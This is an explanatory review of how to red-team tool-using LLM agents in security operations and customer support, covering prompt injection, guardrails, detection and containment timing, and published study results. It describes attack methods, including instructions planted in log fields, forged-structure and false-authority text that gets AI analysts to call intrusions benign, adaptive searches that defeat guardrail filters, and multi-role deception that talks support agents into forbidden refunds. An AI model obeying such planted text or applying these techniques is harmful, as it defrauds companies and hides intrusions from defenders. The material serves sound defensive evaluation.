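# Red-Teaming Tool-Using LLM Agents in Security Operations: Exploit Success, Detection Delay and Time to Containment Before and After Guardrails

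## Tool-using agents in security and customer support

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue or answer the text it receives. Developers turn one into an agent by connecting it to other software, so that its output can trigger a search, a payment or a change to a network. Organisations now use agents to sort security alerts, cut infected computers off from the network, answer customers and pay refunds.

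Attackers can use these powers too. Someone who gets the right text into what a support agent reads may be able to make it pay out money without breaking into anything. Red-teaming an agent means trying such attacks with the owner's permission and measuring the results. Three measurements matter most: how often the attack works (the exploit success rate), how long an alert takes to identify it (the detection delay), and how long the agent can go on doing harm (the time to containment). A red team can tell whether protective controls helped by taking these measurements before and after adding them. No published study appears to do all of this on the same agents, so anyone who wants the comparison has to assemble the method from studies that each test part of it.

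### The agent loop

*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 peer-reviewed papers, distinguishes an agent from a bare model by its loop. A bare model returns one response to one prompt, whereas an agent observes the current state of its task, selects an action, executes it and reasons over the result before selecting the next one, and may repeat this cycle many times. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of the ways to attack agents, describes the same cycle and adds that it ends when the agent reaches its goal, exhausts its budget or refuses to continue.

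The action in the loop is usually a tool call. The model writes structured text that names a tool and fills in the details (which computer, which order, how much money), and ordinary software executes the request, so the model never operates the firewall or payment system directly. Many controls operate between the request and its execution. Dehghantanha recommends treating the model as an untrusted code generator whose output other software must validate before anything runs.

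An attacker's potential gain from an agent depends heavily on the agent's tools, so this section uses two examples. The first is an incident-response agent with tools to query logs, fetch an alert, isolate a host (cut one computer off from the network), block a domain, and reset a user (end that person's sessions and force a new password). The first two tools only read data. The other three make changes, and each does damage when used on the wrong target. For example, isolating the payroll server on payday causes an outage no matter who requested it.

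The second example is a support agent that can look up an order, issue a refund and change the email address on an account. A fraudulent email change may do more harm than a fraudulent refund, because many services send password-reset links to the address on file. Whoever controls that address can often take over the account.

Nie and colleagues also argue that an agent that summarises alerts poses different risks from one that changes access-control policies. They conclude that researchers in the field have built agents that can act but have not yet limited the agents' authority or made their behaviour auditable.

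### What a security operations centre does

The incident-response agent works inside a security operations centre (SOC), the team and systems that watch an organisation's logs and alerts and respond to intrusions. Its main tool is the security information and event management (SIEM) system, a central store of log records from across the organisation, such as sign-ins, network connections and program starts. The SIEM raises an alert when a record matches one of its detection rules.

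Most alerts are false alarms in which a rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern, but the activity behind it is legitimate in that organisation. Only someone who checks the local context can tell. In triage, the first stage of the work, an analyst therefore either closes each alert or escalates it to a more senior analyst. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that an enterprise receives upwards of 3,000 alerts a day and that two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep pace. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives one to five minutes as the typical window for handling an alert. If analysts used the whole window each time, 3,000 alerts would take between 50 and 250 hours of work a day, which makes automating triage attractive.

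How well agents do the job is less clear. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed four days of recorded activity, including a multi-stage attack, through a working SIEM and gave agents 1,247 of the resulting alerts to triage. The agents could search and count alerts and security events, look for unusual patterns and look up hosts, but they had no tool for isolating a machine or changing anything else. The researchers tested five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, and each wrongly closed at least 40.4% of the 225 attack-related alerts. Agents often closed an alert after a search found no records, as though that showed the alert was harmless. The researchers' own design, in which separate agents propose, challenge and judge each decision, wrongly closed 3.1% of the attack-related alerts. It also sent 18.4% of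 all alerts to human analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other five.

These percentages probably don't apply to the agents of late 2026. The main comparison used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and all but five of the attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning. But the agents let attacks through even though nobody in the experiment tried to manipulate them. A red team needs to know this ordinary error rate before it attributes a wrong decision to manipulation.

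Once a SOC confirms an intrusion, it follows a response cycle described by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The 2012 edition of NIST's guidance divided the cycle into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and review. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current edition, maps those phases onto the functions of NIST's broader cybersecurity framework. Three of these functions (Detect, Respond and Recover) make up the incident response itself. The change reflects how incidents have grown, since recovery usually took a day or two in 2012 and now often takes weeks or months.

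The older words remain the useful ones for timing an attack:

- Detection is finding and analysing possible attacks, up to the point where the team declares an incident.
- Containment is stopping the incident from expanding.
- Eradication is removing what the attacker left behind or used to get in, such as malware, breached accounts and exploited weaknesses.
- Recovery is restoring systems to normal operation and confirming that they work.

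Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider automating some containment, such as moving a compromised computer to an isolated network, while ensuring that human responders can still choose actions themselves. An agent with an isolate-host tool is one way to do that, but it is also a new system that can take machines offline.

### How widely organisations use them

The best available figure for AI use in security operations centers (SOCs) comes from the SANS Institute, which trains security staff and does not sell agents, although sponsors support its annual survey. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports on 444 respondents in security operations. It found that 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, 36% as a defined part of the SOC's work and 43% without a defined role for them.

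The question covered AI tools in general, including chat assistants and statistical anomaly detectors as well as agents, so the share of SOCs running agents could be far below 79%. A weaker source gives a figure specific to agents. A partner-contributed article in The Hacker News (2026), which promotes a vendor's SOC agents, says that use of AI agents grew 118% in a year. It attributes the figure to the SOC-CMM report, a survey of roughly 200 SOCs, but omits the starting level. Both surveys cover only security teams, so neither gives a figure for customer support. AI tools were plainly common in SOCs by mid-2026, but these figures don't show how many of those SOCs let an agent isolate a machine.

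### Prompt injection

Attackers mostly reach an agent through the text it reads. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions to the agent, for instance in a customer chat window, hoping to override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in data the agent will read, such as a web page, log field or support ticket. Dehghantanha points out that an indirect attacker need not be a user of the system. A legitimate user makes an ordinary request, and the agent fetches the poisoned content on its own.

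Security work is badly exposed to this. A SIEM is full of text written by outsiders, because an intruder chooses the username in a failed login, the name of a malicious file and the string a browser sends to identify itself to a website. The incident-response agent has to read this text because its job is to examine traces of attackers.

Both kinds of injection work because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of earlier tool calls as a single sequence of text, and computes its next output from the whole sequence. Developers can mark the untrusted parts and tell the model to treat them as data, and training can strengthen that habit. But it remains a learned tendency, and attackers can look for wording on which it fails. An ordinary language model has no separate channel for data like the one that protects databases from malicious text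 in web forms. A program can send a database the command and the data separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command.

The developer can't simply tell the agent to ignore every request in a ticket. A message saying that a kettle arrived broken and asking for a refund is both data and a request the support agent is there to fulfil. The agent has to act on some requests and disregard others, depending on who has the authority to ask for what, and the agent often can't determine this from the text alone.

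According to Dehghantanha, cleaning the input, separating roles and marking off untrusted text all help, but none is yet reliable. The survey says operators should assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

### Guardrails and red teams

If some injected instructions will get through, the operator has to limit the harm they cause. A guardrail is any control, around or inside the agent, that prevents or limits harmful actions. Examples include a filter on incoming tickets and a rule that a person must approve refunds above a set sum. Dehghantanha argues that no single safeguard holds up under the worst inputs and therefore recommends several layers. Every layer can also hinder honest customers and analysts, so any judgement of whether a guardrail was worth adding should take this into account.

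A red team attacks a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses before real attackers do. To test an agent, the team builds a realistic environment, gives the agent a legitimate job, hides an attack in the material it handles, and records everything it does. The record must include times, because a guardrail that blocks no attacks may still lead to earlier detection.

### One attack on a clock

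In a hypothetical case, an attacker files a ticket with a company that uses a support agent. In the ticket, the attacker falsely claims that a refund has already been approved and instructs the agent to pay it, though no refund is due.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The poisoned ticket arrives |
| 10:02 | The agent reads it |
| 10:03 | The false refund goes through |
| 10:15 | An alert fires and identifies the refund as unauthorised |
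| 10:21 | The SOC revokes the agent's credentials |

The exploit success rate is the share of attack runs in which the attacker achieves their goal, such as obtaining a refund. Research papers usually call it the attack success rate (ASR).

Detection delay is the time from when the first unauthorised action takes effect to the first alert that identifies it. Here it runs from 10:03 to 10:15, or 12 minutes. Timing starts at the refund because the company had lost nothing at 10:00 or 10:02, though other starting points are defensible. Time to containment runs from the same moment until the compromised agent can do no further harm, which here is from 10:03 to 10:21, or 18 minutes. It includes the detection delay, so the SOC's reaction took the last six minutes. An agent that handles a ticket every three minutes could have handled about six more in those 18 minutes, some possibly from the same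 attacker.

At 10:21 the money has still not been recovered, and the poisoned ticket may still be in the queue, where a restarted agent would read it again. Deleting the ticket is eradication, while reversing the refund and restarting the agent with new credentials are recovery. Nelson and colleagues list disabling breached user accounts as an example of eradication, but revoking an agent's credentials counts as containment under their own definition because it stops the agent from issuing another refund.

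Both time measures have precedents in ordinary security operations, where teams track mean time to detect and mean time to respond. These are averages over many incidents, and organisations define the exact start and end points differently. Dehghantanha includes Time-to-Contain among seven proposed metrics for agents. Many SOCs still report a cruder measure, the number of incidents handled. Crowley found that this was the most commonly reported metric for the tenth year running, cited by 70% of respondents, and objects that a rising count could mean either a better SOC or a worse threat. Crowley's recommended alternatives include the time from detection to containment.

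In the refund case, that measure gives six minutes, but it would give the same result if the alert had fired a day late. The measurement therefore has to start at the unauthorised action. In a real incident, investigators must reconstruct the time of that action from whatever logs survive. A red team can have the test environment record the refund as it happens, because the team planted the attack.

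## Designing a red-team campaign

Before the first run, a red team should decide who the attacker is, what counts as success and how hard the attacker may try. If it leaves any of these undecided, it may credit a guardrail with an improvement that had another cause.

### The threat model

A threat model is a written description of who the attacker is, what they can write to, what they know about the defences and what they want. An agent that looks safe against one attacker can be vulnerable to another, so a success rate means little without a threat model.

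Dehghantanha sorts attackers into five classes. An outsider uses the agent as any member of the public could. A malicious content provider controls something the agent reads but may never talk to it. A supply-chain attacker tampers with a component such as a plugin. An insider already has access to prompts or credentials. Attackers in the fifth class have taken over an outside service the agent trusts, such as an email account. The first two classes matter most for the support agent, while the incident-response agent mainly faces intruders who leave text in its logs. A team can leave some classes out of a campaign as long as it says which, because the results won't apply to those classes.

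The team should then list every field the attacker can write to. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system that generates attacks on agents automatically, treats the user, the agent's software and any guardrail as trusted, and everything a tool returns as untrusted. Its attacker can write to at least one place that the agent will read. For the support agent, that might be the body of a ticket or an attachment. For the incident-response agent, it might be the username in a failed login, which may hold only a few dozen characters. Pasting a page of text into such a field would test an attack nobody could carry out.

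How much the attacker knows is a harder choice. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of access to the model:

- With full access, the attacker has the model's internal parameters and can calculate how a change to the input would alter the output.
- With partial access, the attacker can only send text, but sees the probabilities the model assigned to its possible outputs.
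- With the least access, the attacker sees only the finished output.

Studies also differ in how much the attacker knows about the guardrail. Nasr and colleagues follow a long-standing convention in security by assuming an attacker who has ample computing power and knows how the defence works. Ma and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know which guardrail the agent has, if any, and learns only whether each attack succeeded. This second assumption suits the support agent better than the incident-response agent, because someone who tricks a company into paying a refund can see the money arrive, while an intruder who gets an alert closed can see only that nobody has responded yet.

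Goals need the same precision. Dehghantanha lists seven, including data theft, fraud, running up the victim's bills and keeping long-term access. For testing, Ma and colleagues define a goal as an action in which the agent either calls a tool the user never asked for (isolating the payroll server when the analyst wanted a summary) or calls the right tool with details the attacker chose (paying a genuine refund into the wrong account). A SOC should also test for omissions, since an intruder may gain most from an agent that closes the alert without responding to the threat.

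### The parts of a scenario

Much of the research on these attacks uses AgentDojo, a public benchmark that simulates settings such as banking, travel booking and office chat, each with its own tools and data. It pairs every ordinary user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, and software then checks whether the agent completed either. Ma and colleagues used three of its settings, with 57 user tasks and 21 attacker goals, which gave 389 attack cases.

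A SOC can build its scenarios the same way. Each one needs its own environment (hosts, users and log records, or customers and orders), a legitimate task, an exact place for the injected text and a rule for success.

The wording of the legitimate task can affect how often an attack succeeds. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user's instructions depended on outside content, then ran a standard fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, with no guardrail. The attack worked in 43.3% of cases when the request spelled everything out, in 63.9% when the agent had to look up details such as a payee, and in 87.5% when the user told it to do whatever a document said. The last figure rests on only four tasks, but security requests such as "work through the new tickets" and "handle this alert" are similarly loose. A campaign that used mostly precise requests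 would probably make both agents look safer than they are.

The injected text needs a specific location, such as the body of one ticket or the username in one failed login. Ma and colleagues let the attacker change only the text there, since rewriting the whole document would arouse suspicion.

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026), a benchmark that attacks agents through working email and chat accounts, builds each case from a channel, a technique for wording or hiding the text, and a goal. Seven channels, twelve techniques and five goals would make 420 combinations, of which 169 were feasible. Labelling cases this way lets a team see where attacks succeed and how much the overall success rate depends on the mix of cases. Group-chat attacks succeeded against all five models tested, but they made up only 15 of the 169 cases, and the models' overall success rates ranged from 10.7% to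 29.6%. A larger share of group-chat cases would have raised those rates.

The team must define a successful attack before the first run. Otherwise it will be tempted to reclassify near misses once it knows which configuration produced them. LivePI counts an attack as successful only if the injected text affected what the agent did and the attacker got the intended result, which excludes errors the injection didn't cause. The team must also decide in advance how to treat cases where the injected text never reached the agent, and how to catch scoring errors.

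Some scenarios should contain no attack, because only legitimate tasks can show how much a guardrail hinders honest users. Ma and colleagues run each user task both with and without an injection. The attack-free scenarios should include some that resemble attacks, such as a customer writing "please ignore my last message" or a genuine order from the security team to isolate an important server.

### A repeatable test bed

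The agent needs working tools but must not be able to harm anyone with them. LivePI ran its agent on a virtual machine with test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, a folder of made-up private data, and a real cryptocurrency wallet with a capped balance. Live channels can expose failures that a simulation misses, such as the delivery of a forbidden email. The equivalent for a SOC is an isolated network of disposable machines and a payment system that moves fake money.

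The made-up data should include canaries, which are unique false records such as a customer who doesn't exist or a password that opens nothing. If one turns up in an outgoing message, the team knows that data leaked and which record it came from.

Everything that defines a configuration has to stay fixed: the model version and its sampling settings, the developer's prompt, the tools and their permissions, and the guardrail's version and thresholds. Dehghantanha recommends storing a digital fingerprint of each prompt and policy with the results so others can check what the team tested. Hosted models need particular care because a provider may change the model without changing its name.

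The team must also restore the environment between runs. After a false refund, the order record shows a refund, and the agent may refuse to pay a second one for that reason alone. A host isolated in one run will still be isolated in the next. Agents with long-term memory may carry an injected instruction into the next run. Some alerting systems suppress repeats of an alert that has just fired, which would distort the measured detection delay.

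The timed record of each run should include the details and result of every tool call. To measure delays, the team also needs timestamps from synchronised clocks for the guardrail's decisions, the SOC's alerts and the revocation of credentials. According to Dehghantanha, the system under test should never grade itself.

### Fixed, automated and human attackers

The simplest attack to run is a fixed list of injected texts that worked on some earlier system. Anyone can rerun it, and it helps show whether an update has broken something. But it is weak evidence of safety, because the texts become outdated and the guardrail's developers may have trained on them. Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's standard fixed attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no guardrail, so almost any guardrail around that model would look nearly perfect in this test.

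An automated attacker writes new text, checks the result and tries again. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) train a small language model to add a suffix to a plain malicious instruction. Most early attempts fail outright, which gives the attacker nothing to learn from, so a second model judges whether each attempt looks more promising than the best so far. With up to 260 attempts for each pairing of task and goal, the method succeeded in 58% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model. The best of six fixed templates succeeded in 23.6%. Part of that gap is probably due to the number of attempts, since a template is one text and the trained attacker could try hundreds.

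Human red-teamers cost more, work more slowly and vary enormously in skill. They are also good at inventing approaches that no list contains.

Nasr and colleagues used automated and human attackers against 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Some of the defences reworded the prompt and others trained the model to resist. A third group put a filter around the model, and the rest relied on a hidden check that the attacker supposedly didn't know about. For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work:

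- A language model trained by trial and error had five attempts in each of 32 sessions per case.
- A search program kept a pool of candidate texts. One language model rewrote the promising ones and another graded the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 attempts per case.
- More than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

These are adaptive attacks, meaning that the attacker adjusts to the defence. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The search program's results on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Pro show how different a guardrail can look under the two kinds of test:

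| Guardrail | Success rate, fixed attack | Success rate, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting (marks text by its source) | 28% | 99% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% |
| MELON (reruns the agent without the user's request and compares tool calls) | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% |

MELON prevented about one successful attack in ten under the search, and PIGuard prevented fewer than one in three, although both appear to solve the problem when tested only against the fixed attack.

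The result doesn't extend to designs that make the agent commit to a plan before it reads any outside text. Nasr and colleagues left these out because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. But the study is strong evidence that a SOC can infer very little about a determined attacker's chances from a low success rate on a fixed list of attacks.

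As a group, the people in the contest did better than the search program. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the program succeeded in 69%. The comparison somewhat favors the people, because their score pools everyone who tried and the program had only one run at each scenario. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program. A team with enough resources should use both human testers and a search program.

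### Attack budgets

The attacker's budget is the number of attempts, the amount of time and the feedback the attacker gets. The team has to state all three and keep them equal across configurations.

The number of attempts allowed can change how effective a guardrail appears. In Nasr and colleagues' search attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful attack took 13 attempts with no guardrail and 46 with PIGuard. If they had stopped at 20 attempts, the search would still have broken at least half of the unguarded cases but at most about a third of those behind PIGuard, so the guardrail would have looked much stronger than it did at 800. Slowing an attacker down is useful, especially if failed attempts set off alerts, but a team should report it as a delay rather than as immunity.

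A campaign needs a time limit as well as a limit on attempts, because a guardrail can slow each attempt. An attacker with an hour may then make fewer attempts, even though the number allowed is the same.

The effect of feedback is less predictable. Ma and colleagues tested this with PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, where their attacker normally learned only how often each text worked. When they also revealed why each attempt had failed and what scores the filter had assigned, the success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, largely because the attacker concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote text that was less persuasive to the agent. Giving the attacker twice as many rounds raised the rate to 30.8%.

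Human effort is the hardest part to equalise. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, each challenge came in versions with and without a guardrail, and participants didn't know whether one was present. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. PromptGuard probably didn't help the attackers, but participants chose where to spend their effort, and some may have submitted many weak attempts to one version and a few polished ones to the other. A team using human attackers should therefore fix the hours and the number of submissions for each configuration.

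### Generating attacks against a particular guardrail

AutoDojo automates the work of adapting to a guardrail. It takes one target at a time, which is a place the attacker can write to together with a goal. It starts by trying existing attacks on the guarded agent and ranking them by how often they work, then repeats three steps:

1. A language model (Gemini 3.1 Pro in the main experiments) reads the five best entries, guesses what sort of defence is present and recommends a change of approach.
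2. The same model writes one new injection on that basis.
3. The test environment inserts the text and runs the agent on the user tasks that read it. The number of successes becomes the new entry's score.

After six rounds, the program returns the best injection it has written. Scoring each text across several tasks is sensible because a real attacker plants it without knowing what the next user will ask. It also helps distinguish texts that work reliably from those that succeeded by chance. In the experiments, this process succeeded more often than the fixed attack against many of the ten guardrails tested, though several that restrict the agent's actions remained effective.

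AutoDojo must return newly written text even when one of the attacks it started from works better. Ma and colleagues set this rule to isolate what adaptation adds, but it means some of their success rates fall below the fixed attack's. A red team that copies the method should instead use whichever text works best, as a real attacker would.

The other choice was to save money by running two LLM-based guardrails on a cheaper model while developing the attacks, then switching them to GPT-4o for the final measurement. The attacker had therefore practised on slightly different guardrails from the ones it then faced, so Ma and colleagues treat the resulting success rates as lower bounds.

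### Comparing before and after

A before-and-after comparison needs two rounds. In the first, the team runs every scenario under both configurations with the same injected text, changing only the guardrail. Each scenario serves as its own control, so the result can't depend on which configuration got the harder cases.

The team should run the guarded and unguarded tests in random order. If all the unguarded runs come first, the effects of anything else that changes during the campaign can be mistaken for the guardrail's effect. The provider may update the model, and the analysts will probably get better at recognising the red team's tricks, which would shorten the detection delay in later runs regardless of the guardrail. Dehghantanha recommends spreading the tests over time to deal with this sort of drift.

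The first round measures how well the guardrail protects against existing attacks. The second estimates how much of that protection remains after attackers adapt to the guardrail. For a fair comparison, attackers must have had the same budget to improve their attacks on the unguarded agent as they have to adapt to the guardrail.

Changing anything else when adding a guardrail can ruin the before-and-after comparison. Suppose a company replaces GPT-4o-mini with Claude Haiku 4.5 and installs PromptGuard on the same day. In Ma and colleagues' results for the fixed attack, the success rate would drop from 58.6% to zero. Almost none of that drop would be due to PromptGuard, since it lowered the rate only to 54.2% on the old model, and the new model was already at 0.3% without it. A company that has to change both can test all four combinations of model and guardrail.

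A changed prompt is easier to overlook. If a developer installs a filter and also adds the line "never refund more than £50 without approval" to the prompt, that line is a second guardrail, and the test can't show which of the two helped.

Changing the attack set can make a useful guardrail look harmful. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the adaptive search succeeded in every case without a guardrail and in 71% of cases against PIGuard. The fixed attack succeeded in 30% of cases without a guardrail, so a team that compared that figure with the 71% would conclude that PIGuard more than doubled the risk. The set can also change by accident. One filter in the same study deleted the secret that the attacker was trying to steal, which made some goals impossible. Nasr and colleagues excluded those goals when scoring that filter, which is defensible, but its score therefore covers a different set of cases from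 the other guardrails' scores.

One run with a guardrail and one without can't establish the guardrail's effect, even if the comparison is otherwise clean. In *Large Empirical Case Study*, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini with Go-Explore, an algorithm that keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and returns to them to try new moves. One pair of 150-second runs produced 1 finding without a guardrail and 4 with one. This doesn't show that the guardrail made the agent less safe, because a finding was only an alert from the researchers' own detector. They estimated that 70% to 90% of alerts were false alarms, and neither run contained a verified attack. The agent also made 16 tool calls with the guardrail and 2 without, so it had more chances to trigger an alert.

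Chance alone could easily produce that difference. The two runs used the same random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices. When Bhatt and colleagues ran a single unguarded configuration with five different seeds, they got 16, 0, 1, 4 and 2 findings, so both 1 and 4 occurred without any guardrail. A team should therefore repeat its runs or use many scenarios, with more needed to detect a smaller improvement. It should also report the share of planned scenarios in which the attack worked, because the number of findings from an open-ended search has no fixed total to compare it with.

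### An invented campaign

In a hypothetical campaign, a company tests whether a guardrail, a check that can refuse a tool call before it executes, protects its incident-response agent and its support agent. Its red team writes 60 attack scenarios for each agent. In the incident-response scenarios, an intruder plants text in log fields, file names and alerts to get the agent to isolate a healthy server, reset the wrong user or close a genuine alert. In the support scenarios, a supposed customer files a ticket to obtain a refund that isn't due or to change the email address on someone else's account.

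| Agent | Attack scenarios | Runs without the guardrail | Runs with the guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident response | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Customer support | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 120 | 120 | 120 |

The team keeps the model, prompt, tools and permissions the same throughout, as well as the injected text in each scenario. It runs the 240 tests in random order, restores the environment after each one and doesn't tell the analysts on duty which configuration they are watching. Separately from the 240, it tests legitimate tasks under both configurations and runs a further round in which the attacker adapts to the guardrail.

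## How incident-response and support agents are attacked

An intruder who wants to mislead the incident-response agent has to leave text in evidence the agent will examine later. Someone who wants a refund from the support agent can ask for it directly, argue if the agent refuses, and try again later. Researchers have mostly studied these attacks separately and in simulated companies.

### Logs as a channel for attackers

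Intruders can write text into a log through the usernames they try, the user agent (the string that identifies their browser) and the address (URL) of each page they request. A web server usually records the URL, and an attacker who uses a script instead of a browser can put almost any text in it. Intruders can also use the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into network addresses. An intruder who controls one machine inside the company can make it look up a name of up to 253 characters, and the DNS log will keep it.

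Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, call this log-substrate prompt injection. They distinguish it from planting text in a document or web page, where the attacker has to hope that an agent reads it. With logs, the company's own systems record hostile requests and pass them to whoever investigates. A single request can carry both the break-in attempt and an instruction telling the agent to ignore it.

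Cloud services add more of these fields, such as the names of stored files. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes a system in which a language model investigates activity around decoys, which are fake cloud resources that legitimate users have no reason to touch. This normally makes decoy alerts some of the most trustworthy a SOC receives, but it also means that intruders write much of what the decoys' records contain. The model therefore reads more attacker-written text than it would elsewhere.

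The paper proposes a test for this but does not run it. The tester would plant instructions in file names and user-agent strings, then check whether the model follows them, whether it makes any unintended tool calls, and whether the planted string appears word for word in the final report. The string should appear because it is evidence of an attack, and omitting it would hide that evidence from the analyst.

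### What planted text does to an AI analyst

Pandey and Bhujang measured how well planted log text works. Their attacker is an outsider with no password who can send traffic to the company's public servers. The attacker knows that a language model reads the logs somewhere but hasn't seen its prompt. The researchers generated artificial records of hostile activity, such as attempts to inject database commands, try stolen passwords or smuggle data out through DNS lookups. They then added planted text to one randomly chosen field in each malicious record, using four kinds of text:

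- A direct override tells the model to ignore its instructions and call the record harmless.
- A false claim of authority poses as a note from SOC staff who have already approved the activity.
- Forged structure imitates the formatting around the record, so that the record seems to end early and a verdict of "benign" seems to follow.
- Fake encoding makes an override look like encoded machine output, although nothing in it is really encoded.

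The analyst was GPT-4o-mini, which was asked either to classify the record, summarise it or recommend a response. It had either no defence or one of three. Structured prompting put tags around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The phrase filter replaced suspicious wording before the model read it. The fixed-output defence used the structured prompt and also limited the answer to a set of labels or prewritten sentences.

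Pandey and Bhujang tested all 48 combinations of four kinds of text, three tasks and four setups, running each on 120 malicious records and 80 harmless ones. An attack on classification succeeded if the model labelled a malicious record benign, and an attack on the response succeeded if the model recommended doing nothing or advised against escalating. An attack on a summary also succeeded if the model left the intrusion out.

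| Task and planted text | No defence | Structured prompt | Phrase filter | Fixed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, direct override | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Classification, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification, forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, direct override | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
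| Response, direct override | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| Response, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Response, forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Fake encoding never worked, but a red team can infer little from this about text that an attacker has actually encoded. Direct overrides never worked on classification either, probably because developers train models to resist that familiar wording. A red team that tried only direct overrides would have judged the undefended classifier safe, even though a fake note from a colleague could get two-thirds of malicious records past it.

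Summarising was the most vulnerable task, since the model has to choose what to mention. In one case it described an obvious database injection attempt as routine application traffic. When attacks used forged structure and no defence was in place, 96% of summaries omitted the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. Almost none explicitly called it benign, so a monitor searching for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these failures.

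Averaged over every task and kind of text, the success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 17.3% with structured prompting, 13.2% with the phrase filter and 11.8% with fixed outputs. These averages give half their weight to direct overrides and fake encoding, which a real attacker would soon abandon. An attacker who used the most effective text for each task would have succeeded about 68% of the time with no defence, 30% with fixed outputs and 26% with the phrase filter. The phrase filter's slight lead here could easily be chance, since Pandey and Bhujang put the margin of error on their main results at 7 to 9 percentage points.

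Fixed outputs unexpectedly made the classifier more vulnerable to false claims of authority, which fooled it in 33% of cases, compared with 15% under structured prompting alone. Pandey and Bhujang suspect that when the model has to choose from a few labels, its deference to the supposed colleague leads it to choose "benign" more often.

They also built a simulated analyst, a program whose answers followed success rates from earlier research. It predicted that direct overrides would get 92% of malicious records past an undefended classifier, but the overrides got none past GPT-4o-mini. A red team therefore shouldn't use a stand-in for the model it is testing, or assume that a figure from an older model still holds.

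The same caution applies to this study. GPT-4o-mini is a small model, and an old one by late 2026. The records were artificial, and real logging systems cut off long fields and rearrange others, which might help or hinder an attacker. The attacker also couldn't see the results and revise the text in response.

The biggest gap for a team testing the incident-response agent is that this analyst had no tools. An agent that can search might check whether the claimed approval exists, or look at what the same network address did next. But every search can bring in more text written by the attacker, and an agent with an isolate-host tool can act on a wrong conclusion. Pandey and Bhujang expect tool-using agents to be more exposed overall, but they didn't test any.

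The triage experiment by Tsegai and colleagues suggests that letting the agent investigate further may not be enough. Even without planted instructions, four of the five standard approaches closed at least 88% of the attack alerts for which their searches found nothing. An intruder might exploit this without planting any instructions, for example by using a different address for each step so that the obvious search finds nothing.

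Asking the agent to check its own work introduced more errors than it fixed. One approach corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132 right ones to wrong. In both cases, the model reviewed its decision with the earlier investigation still in its context, where any planted text would also have remained.

### Talking the support agent into breaking policy

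A customer can attack a support agent openly. Companies typically give these agents a policy, written in ordinary language, on who may have a refund, when a customer can cancel an order and what proof of identity an account change requires. If the agent itself decides whether the policy allows a request, the customer can try to persuade it to approve one that the policy forbids. This takes no technical skill and is much like the fraud that call centres have long faced.

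*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) adapted tau-bench, a public benchmark in which one language model plays a customer and another plays the service agent of an airline or online shop. The benchmark's customers don't try to cheat, so the researchers first had to find requests that the policy forbids. For the airline, they ran an agent with no policy, compared its actions with the correct ones and checked the differences by hand. This produced 20 scenarios, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket. For the shop, they added a rule that the agent must verify the customer's identity before any sensitive action, which produced another 30 scenarios.

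Their attack system, CRAFT, divides the work among four language-model roles:

1. The first reads the company's policy and picks out the rules that stand in the way.
2. The second invents a false premise that would satisfy those rules, for instance that the customer bought insurance.
3. The third lists true facts that the customer should avoid mentioning, such as having a basic economy fare.
4. The fourth holds the conversation and adjusts to the agent's replies.

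With GPT-4o as both attacker and agent, CRAFT got the airline's agent to take the forbidden action in 70.0% of runs. Emotional appeals succeeded in 50.0%, plain insistence in 47.5%, and a well-known jailbreak (a prompt meant to make a model abandon its rules) in 35.0%. A customer who simply asked, with no strategy, succeeded in 42.5%.

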